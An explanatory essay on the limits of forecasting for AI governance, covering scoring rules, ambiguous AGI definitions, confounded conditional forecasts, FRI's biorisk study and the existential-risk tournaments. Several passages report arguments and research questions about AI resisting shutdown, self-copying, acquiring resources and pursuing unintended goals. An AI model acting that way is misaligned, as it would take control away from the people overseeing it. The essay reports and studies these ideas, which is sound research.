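# Why forecasting struggles with AI governance questions

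## What is a forecast about AI, and how is it judged?

Forecasting means stating in advance how likely an event is, when it will happen, or how large some quantity will be. Forecasts matter in AI governance, the study of the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use advanced AI. A government that expects machines to outperform most professionals in three years has reason to act differently from one that expects this in thirty. Officials also want to know how likely a disaster is and whether a proposed law would make it less likely.

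A forecast in this sense includes a number, because readers can misinterpret words. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at about 30%, and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant that the odds were not too good, but Kennedy apparently thought they were better than that (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, 2019). Vague wording also protects forecasters from being proved wrong, since "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

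### The questions policymakers ask

Questions about AI policy fall into three kinds: capability milestones, effects of a policy, and catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run several large studies of AI risk, asked about a capability milestone in one study. Participants were asked whether, by 2100, there would be AI systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains.

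For catastrophes, FRI asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes both questions in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on such estimates without stating them, and that a published figure at least lets readers see how much they disagree with it.

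One question about the effect of a policy is whether fewer people would die in AI-related accidents over the following ten years if the United States required a licence to train the largest AI models. The forecaster has to estimate what would happen both with and without the requirement, but only one of those futures will arrive. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, met this problem in a forecasting tournament that it ran from 2011. One of its questions was whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear detonation if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would do so if the committee did not. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 344 questions from the tournament in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Of these, 72 had this conditional form, and the researchers could score only the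 half whose condition came true.

### How a question is written and settled

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide what happened, a step forecasters call resolution. Most of the work in writing a question is preparing for this step. IARPA once asked whether there would be a "significant" outbreak of the H5N1 bird flu virus in China in 2012. It defined "significant" as at least 20 infections and five casualties, and set a closing date of 30 December. These details let people who disagree about what counts as significant still agree on the answer.

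*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the main public forecasting websites, sets out the usual components of a forecasting question. The writer defines every term, names an authoritative source that will decide the matter, says what happens if that source stops publishing, and works through borderline cases beforehand. Forecasters can change their answers until the closing date, and the outcome should be known by the resolution date. The site's administrators decide how the question resolves, and its writer has no say. Metaculus also recommends a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant, looking at the future, could say for certain if the criteria had been met. The guidelines give the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not give it as a question for which this test is hard to meet, because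 nobody has settled how to tell such a goal from one they did give it.

Forecasts come from several sources, which differ in what the forecaster stands to gain or lose. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to a large group and report the median and the spread. Economists have answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters on inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Surveys reach many specialists cheaply, but respondents usually lose nothing by answering carelessly. In a tournament, participants answer a common set of questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) added debate, so that experts and practised forecasters could try to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus also run tournaments, with cash prizes and public leaderboards. They keep many other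 questions open to volunteers, who can revise their answers as news comes in. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

An analyst who forecasts with a model writes down assumptions and computes the forecast from them. Several analysts have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it would need about as many computations as the human brain, and then estimating that number. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the assumptions in this approach are far shakier than the physics behind estimates of asteroid risk. Because the assumptions are written down, though, critics can see which ones to dispute.

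### Outside view and inside view

A car insurer can easily estimate the probability that a customer will have an accident. It looks at similar drivers, perhaps everyone in the same city, and counts how many had accidents. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from, and the share who had accidents is the base rate. Forecasters take the outside view when they start from a base rate, and the inside view when they start from the details of the case itself and reason forward.

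Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, illustrates the contrast using the example of someone thinking of founding a company. To take the outside view, the founder looks up how often start-ups succeed, how often new businesses of any kind do, and how friends' start-ups have fared. To take the inside view, the founder breaks the path to success into steps and gives each a probability. The two estimates can differ widely, and a founder with a good plan will be tempted to ignore the outside view.

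Skilled forecasters use both, usually in that order. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the share of past four-month periods in which such incidents had occurred, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without one. This method requires a suitable reference class, and deciding which past cases belong in it takes judgement even for ordinary events, let alone for the arrival of a new kind of technology.

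### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Calibration is necessary for a good forecaster but far from sufficient. Moore and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning in a city where it rains on half of all days. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they never separate wet days from dry ones. A good score has to reward that separation as well as calibration.

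The Brier score does so. For a question with two outcomes, take the probability given to each, subtract 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the one that did not, square the differences and add them. If p is the probability given to the event, the score is

(p − 1)² + (1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² + ((1 − p) − 1)² if it does not.

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Some writers keep only one of the two squares, which halves every score and makes the scale run from 0 to 1, so scores from different studies can be compared only after checking which version each study uses. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Reversing the sign turns it into a penalty, −ln(p), where lower is again better.

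Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass a certain test by December. One says 10%, the other says 60%, and the system passes. The 10% forecaster's Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and their logarithmic penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. The 60% forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and their logarithmic penalty is −ln(0.6) = 0.51. If the system had failed, the 10% forecaster would have had the lower score on both measures.

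| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log penalty if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.1 × 1.62 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Reporting 0% or 20% instead worsens the expected score to 0.20.

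The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rules hardly matters for everyday questions, but it matters a good deal for very unlikely disasters because the rules diverge at extreme probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 1.96 and just under 2.00, which are nearly equal, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.61 and 6.91. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets a Brier score of 2 and an infinite logarithmic penalty, so their average logarithmic penalty stays infinite however well they forecast later.

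The 60% forecaster's win in the example is weak evidence of skill. The true chance may have been 10%, and the event the one case in ten. If both forecasters gave the same answers to a long run of such questions, the 10% forecaster would average 0.18 and the 60% forecaster 0.68, but the worse forecaster would still have a one-in-ten chance of winning on any single question. Most rivals' forecasts are much closer together than 10% and 60%, and the closer they are, the more questions it takes to tell which forecaster is better.

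The China Sea question turned out this way when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death on 11 December 2011, making the answer yes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams trained in probability averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams were clearly better over the whole tournament, so judging forecasters by this question alone would have favoured the less accurate group.

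### What Tetlock found

Tetlock applied this kind of scoring to political judgement in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models, and those forecasting outside their own field did no worse than those inside it. "Foxes", who drew on many small ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big one. Tetlock and colleagues later cautioned that the study had no public winners or losers and that he had not designed it to draw out participants' best forecasts, though many readers had taken the book to show that experts do no better than chance.

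The IARPA tournament did aim at the best possible performance. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by enough that IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. In experiments during the tournament, the project's researchers found that about 45 minutes of training in probability improved accuracy for the rest of the forecasting year, and that people in teams did better than people working alone.

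After the first year, the researchers named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them into teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average. They also worked harder, revising each forecast far more often than other participants did. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found strong evidence that superforecasters beat the general public and simple models, but no robust evidence that they beat experts in the subject.

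The tournament was well suited to showing forecasting skill. IARPA chose questions with unambiguous criteria, most of which would resolve within a year, and left out those where a sensible answer lay below 10% or above 90%. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters answered dozens of them and received updated scores whenever one closed. Differences in skill appeared early. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the remaining two years. Forecasters were also well calibrated. Across nearly half a million forecasts, Moore and colleagues found that participants were on average 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and right 63.3% of the time. The experts in Tetlock's earlier study had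 lacked training, practice and prompt feedback, and some of their questions concerned events five years away.

Even in the tournament, forecasts were much less accurate when the outcome was further away. On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.25 in the first week to 0.07 in the last. Untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 to 0.26. Superforecasters a few months from the outcome were therefore about as accurate as untrained people in the final week.

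Questions about AI governance seldom resolve soon, come in large numbers or give forecasters quick feedback. Specialists who have read the same arguments give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by orders of magnitude, and answers change when the same question is worded differently. No set of past events gives a base rate that all sides accept. Forecasts about AI that have already come due have a poor record, and many of those that matter most for policy will not come due in time to be scored.

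## Why are governance questions hard to ask and to settle?

Before anyone can forecast an event, someone has to define what would count as it happening. For the bird flu outbreak, IARPA's question writers did this with two thresholds and a closing date. Much of what policymakers want to know about AI is hard to define this way, and more skilled forecasters would not solve that problem.

### Defining the outcome

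"Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2014) meant a system that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wanted to predict a similar milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of AI researchers that set the bar at all or almost all tasks humans can do now. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures these with tests that psychologists developed for people.

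These definitions describe different events. A system with no body might match a well-educated adult on every mental test and still fail the survey's definition because it could not lift patients or mend pipes. A system that did most jobs passably but could not do the hardest research would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but perhaps not the survey's. A labour ministry might care most about the first threshold to affect jobs, while a security agency might care most about one that none of the three definitions covers.

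The forecast date for AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. Metaculus runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI system, whose criteria include a school-level maths exam and an old video game, and another, with stricter criteria, on the first "general" system. In June 2026 the median forecasts were June 2028 and February 2033. Later in the year they were September 2027 and November 2030, still more than three years apart. Either date could appear in a headline about "when AGI will arrive".

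Sempere reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely. "Existential risk" is also ambiguous, since it can mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential, and nobody has said how to measure that potential. Question writers can either leave such terms loose and accept that forecasters will be answering slightly different questions, or spend a lot of effort defining them precisely.

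Making governance questions precise creates a further problem, which one of Metaculus's oldest AI questions illustrates. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, defined parity by an exam. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting identical questions to a machine and three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet, and a disinterested third party marks the answers blind. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

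This is a respectable attempt at a clear criterion. In late November 2025 the question was still open and had about 2,800 forecasters. The community forecast was 96%, down slightly from about 98% in October 2024. The question closes to forecasts in 2035 and should resolve in 2040.

It is hard to say what a government should do with the 96%. The exam covers two hours of academic questions and does not show whether a system can run a project for months, replace an office's staff or evade its operators' control. A good exam result is evidence of other abilities in people, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that AI's abilities do not go together in the same way, so a test that predicts a person's career may reveal little about what a machine can do.

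Somebody also has to hold the exam, and the Metaculus text assumes that this will happen. In Manifold's prediction-market version of the question, *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, if nobody runs the test, the market resolves to the probability its author assigns to an existing system being able to pass. Traders, who put the chance at 74%, are therefore partly forecasting one person's opinion.

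Questions about company conduct face another kind of vagueness, in the companies' own commitments. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write a question on whether leading AI developers would break their safety commitments, which at the time contained few specifics. Google DeepMind's framework described protections that "may" apply to its models. OpenAI promised to "focus our efforts" on safety if a model reached a critical level of risk, without saying what that involved. Anthropic promised security that would make theft of its models by non-state attackers "unlikely", without giving a figure.

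The essay first settles for a narrower question about who would sit on Anthropic's board. A later question covers broken commitments, but interprets them as leniently as possible. Anthropic would count as breaking its promise on theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought such theft "not unlikely" and the company then made no attempt to improve security. Few observers would dispute a "yes" on those terms, but the answer could be "no" even if Anthropic had backslid a good deal.

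One partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, has proposed. Sempere thinks this helps, but it costs more and makes forecasting dull, and some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous even then.

### Waiting for the answer

Even a clear question can fail if its answer comes too late. A Metaculus question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI has a community forecast of 1%, from 168 forecasters. If the answer turns out to be yes, no forecaster will be alive to receive points for predicting it.

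This breaks the scoring rules as well as spoiling the prize. The Brier rule rewards honesty only if the organisers can score both outcomes. Take someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10%. In every world where a score arrives, humanity has survived, so a forecast of p earns a penalty of

p² + ((1 − p) − 1)² = 2p²,

which is smallest when p is 0. Whatever these forecasters believe, the rule pays them to say that extinction is impossible. The 168 people on Metaculus may well have answered sincerely, but the scoring did nothing to make them.

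Good outcomes distort incentives too. Sempere's example is a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster who correctly answers yes collects the reward when money has lost most of its value to them, so it is more profitable to answer no.

Other questions depend on a separate question that hasn't been resolved. Metaculus has a pair of questions on when a country of at least a million people will adopt a universal basic income, one assuming that machines reach parity with humans by 2040 and the other assuming that they don't. It opened the pair in 2021 and closed it to forecasts in March 2025, but it can't settle either one until the parity question resolves.

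Organisers have tried to get round the delay. They can ask about an earlier event that should be correlated with the distant one, but someone then has to judge how closely the two are linked. They can also ask forecasters to predict what another group will say in a year, or reward them for predicting one another's answers, which is called reciprocal scoring. These two methods produce scores sooner, but the scores measure how well forecasters predict other people's answers, not the event itself.

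Sempere also describes a more awkward case, in which people hold strong views about how AI will eventually turn out but none about the next few years that they would bet on. He draws this lesson from a series of debates in late 2021 involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The participants disagreed profoundly, but this did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. If the pessimists expect the world to look normal until an AI system suddenly turns on its makers, no earlier observation can prove them wrong. Sempere doubts that forecasting can do much about this except point it out.

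### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a widely read forecast of an AI disaster may change the outcome by leading people to prevent it. Sempere calls this the prevention paradox. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 20% if nobody acts, that governments act only on published estimates of 10% or more, and that their action cuts the risk to 2%. Then no published estimate can be correct, because any estimate of 10% or more lowers the risk to 2%, and any lower estimate leaves it at 20%.

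If governments increase their efforts more gradually as the published figure rises, some intermediate forecast will match the risk that remains after they respond to it. To find that forecast, the forecaster has to predict how readers will react, which is a question about politics more than about AI. A successful warning also hurts the forecaster's record. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 20% chance and the warning prevents it, they get a worse score than someone who dismissed the risk, and critics can cite the episode as a false alarm.

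Organisers could instead ask for the risk if nobody takes any measures, but they could score that question only if nobody did. Once somebody takes a measure, the condition is false and they have to void the question. Similarly, only half of IARPA's conditional forecasts could be scored. The cases that can be scored are also likely to be those where people saw least reason to worry.

The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains how researchers extrapolate from these to the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody deflected the small asteroids, so the record shows what happens without mitigation. If a space agency pushed a large one off course, astronomers could still calculate where it would have gone.

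AI has no equivalent record. Developers test their systems and train them to refuse some requests, partly because customers want products that behave well, and laws on fraud and product safety applied to AI before AI-specific laws existed. Someone asked for the risk "with no measures" has to decide which of these to exclude. Excluding all of them describes a world that was never likely, while keeping the usual ones builds some mitigation into the baseline. Two forecasters who agree on every fact can still give different numbers because they exclude different measures.

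### Risk given a pause and risk because of a pause

Policymakers usually want to compare two futures, such as one in which governments pause the development of advanced AI and one in which they do not. The natural approach is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of how likely a catastrophe is if there is a pause and one of how likely it is if there is none. Even perfect forecasts of this kind can lead policymakers to choose the wrong policy.

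Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. In 200 of them AI is dangerous, and a catastrophe follows 40% of the time without a pause and 20% of the time with one. In the other 800 AI is fairly safe, and the figures are 5% and 2.5%. A pause therefore halves the risk in both groups. But governments are much more likely to pause when they see warning signs, so suppose they pause in 80% of the dangerous worlds and only 5% of the safer ones.

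| | Worlds that pause | Catastrophes after a pause | Worlds that do not pause | Catastrophes without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 160 | 32 | 40 | 16 |
| Fairly safe | 40 | 1 | 760 | 38 |
| Total | 200 | 33 (16.5%) | 800 | 54 (6.75%) |

The conditional forecasts put the risk at 16.5% with a pause and 6.75% without one. These figures are correct, but they combine the effect of a pause with evidence about how dangerous the world is. Four in five worlds with a pause are dangerous, compared with one in 20 worlds without one. A minister who took the forecasts as advice would therefore wrongly conclude that pausing more than doubles the risk.

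To find the causal effect, keep the mixture of worlds fixed and change only the policy. If all 1,000 worlds paused, the risk would be

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6%,

and if none did, it would be

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

Scoring cannot fix this, because a proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster who says 16.5%, which is how often catastrophes follow pauses in this example. The 6% is how often catastrophes would happen if governments paused regardless of the danger, and nobody will observe that.

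Researchers normally close this gap with a randomised trial. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the treated and untreated groups start out alike, so the treatment caused any later difference beyond what chance would produce. No one can randomly assign national pauses. But a question writer can narrow the gap by fixing in advance the facts that would drive both the policy and the danger, for example by asking about the danger with and without a pause after the same alarming test result.

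### FRI's study of AI and biological risk

The best attempt so far at forecasts that depend on policy is about biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked each for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which LLMs reached a specified capability, and for others in which governments and companies had adopted safeguards.

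The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. Generalist forecasters gave similar answers. To study safeguards, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert then put the risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% with two safeguards in place: AI companies protected their models against "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a system into ignoring its restrictions), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

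| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The design avoids several of the problems above. The event has a threshold and a year, the virology test has a measurable pass mark, and a legislature could vote on the screening law. Comparing 1.25% with 0.4% also holds the AI capability constant, which removes one of the main ways a conditional forecast can mislead. The comparison could still mislead, because a world whose major economies have agreed on screening probably differs from others in how well it is governed.

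Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. Within months of the survey, FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025. This gave anyone who accepted the experts' conditional forecast a reason to raise their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not do this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists whom FRI surveyed after o3's result. The event they forecast was slightly broader, because it also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, yet their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. These were different people from those in the first study, and some may not have known about o3 or trusted the test. The experts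 in the first study may also have read an early pass as a sign that AI in general was advancing fast. If so, their 1.5% would have included much more than the effect of AI being good at virology problems.

The later survey was built around a randomised trial, so its forecasts can be compared with a measured causal effect, which is rarely possible. Active Site, a non-profit research group, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use several LLMs available in summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four, and the difference was not statistically significant.

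With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from LLMs, and its result may not apply to later models. Still, the result is surprising given o3's performance on the virology test. AI had passed a written threshold that experts associated with a fivefold rise in risk, yet a few months later LLMs gave beginners in the lab no detectable help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cautions that such tests often miss the complications of real laboratory work. The parity exam has the same weakness. Its criterion is easy to check because it leaves out much of what makes the event matter.

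The trial also did not settle how likely an epidemic is. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median moved from 0.3% to 0.2%. When FRI asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did, the median rose to 0.7%. Forecasters thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk. The trial measured the effect on skill, but forecasters still had to judge who would want to cause an epidemic and what else would stop them.

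Biological risk also limits how openly people can argue about a forecast. FRI left questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main part of its 2022 tournament because written reasoning might have given an attacker useful ideas. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants gave only numerical forecasts, in surveys before and after the main part, so readers have no arguments to check.

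### Questions tied to decisions

Few forecasting questions about AI bear as directly on a decision as FRI's question on screening. Sempere complains that most add to a general picture of the field without informing any upcoming decision. His example is a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. It opened with questions about how many language-processing papers researchers would post online by 2030, how much software and information services would contribute to US output, and how much computing power a dollar spent on graphics chips would buy. All three can be resolved, but it is hard to name an official who would act differently after learning the answers.

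This departs from forecasting's recent history, since the US government first paid for tournaments to improve intelligence reports that fed directly into decisions. Sempere suggests asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or how a funder will later rate its own grants. He has also found it more useful for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that includes predictions than to publish the predictions alone.

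He concedes that questions tied to decisions may be worse as forecasting questions. Whether research has "succeeded" or a grant was worthwhile is a matter of opinion, so a question about either fails the clairvoyant test, which a question about the number of papers easily passes. Organisers who want many clean, scorable questions will therefore tend to ask about the number of papers, even when a funder would learn more from a forecast about the grant.

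## How far apart are the experts, and does debate bring them closer?

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), FRI offered the 169 participants money to persuade one another. After four months of debate, few had changed their minds, and the two main groups were still far apart on AI.

### How the tournament worked

Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback comes so slowly. The XPT therefore paid participants for more than accuracy.

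About half the participants were superforecasters. The rest were specialists in threats such as AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and climate change, typically from academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis that draws on the tournament's forecasts. Between June and October the participants worked through 59 questions in four stages, and most spent dozens of hours doing so. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups. In the last stage, participants read another team's reasoning before settling on their final numbers.

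The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for correctly predicting the answers of both superforecasters and experts. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

"Catastrophe" again meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The medians below come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with FRI and cover 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

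| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups disagreed most in relative terms about the near future, where both thought the risk was small. For extinction by 2100, the ratio between their estimates fell to eight, but the gap in percentage points was much larger.

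Participants also disagreed widely within the groups, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the tournament's data, converts everyone's answers on extinction by 2100 into annual risks. Leaving out people who answered zero, the 5th percentile for AI was 1.21 in 100 million a year, or about one in a million by 2100. Of the rest, one in twenty therefore gave a probability at least 4,000 times lower than the median superforecaster's.

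Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Superforecasters scored higher than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

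### What four months of argument changed

Team members who gave low figures doubted that an AI could kill people in the remotest places, or would gain anything by trying. They expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI out of critical systems. Those who gave high figures replied that an AI might have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that humans need, and that it might need to succeed only once. They thought companies would hand critical systems over to AI because doing so would be efficient. The sceptics also cited 75 years of overly optimistic AI forecasts, while their opponents pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

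The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. They find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

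The first finding is weak evidence for their explanation. Someone who expects AI to be harmless until it becomes very powerful would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain that way, because misjudging what other people think is a mistake no matter how large the true risk is.

The format may also have been at fault. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he met. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to cover more, which left little time for important disagreements. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to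 look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey showed him the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

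### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with a single topic and far fewer people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

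The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. A collapse counted only if the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

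The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though not only because of the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

McCluskey's complaint about the XPT applies much less here. Participants had only one topic, and FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not.

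### Looking for a question that would settle it

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which here meant questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and would change someone's estimate for 2100. For each candidate they gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and their estimate of the risk after a yes and after a no. FRI's example is a concerned participant who starts at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. This person would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The numbers fit together, because

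0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The best crux that the two groups shared was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

Suppose a concerned participant gives it 30%, and would move from 25% to 32% after a yes and to 22% after a no. (These figures are invented, but the sceptics' are real.) The gap starts at 24.9 percentage points. It widens to 31 points after a yes, because the concerned side moves further than the sceptics do, and narrows to 21.9 after a no. An observer who puts the chance of a yes halfway between the two sides, at 15.5%, expects a gap of

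0.155 × 31 + 0.845 × 21.9 = 23.3 points,

which is about 6% smaller. The real crux did about as well, reducing an average gap of 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The gap shrinks in this calculation only because the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is. If they had given it the same probability, the observer would expect no narrowing, since neither side expects the evidence to shift its view in any particular direction on average. So only questions on which the groups already make different predictions can be expected to bring them together, and FRI found few of those for the years before 2030.

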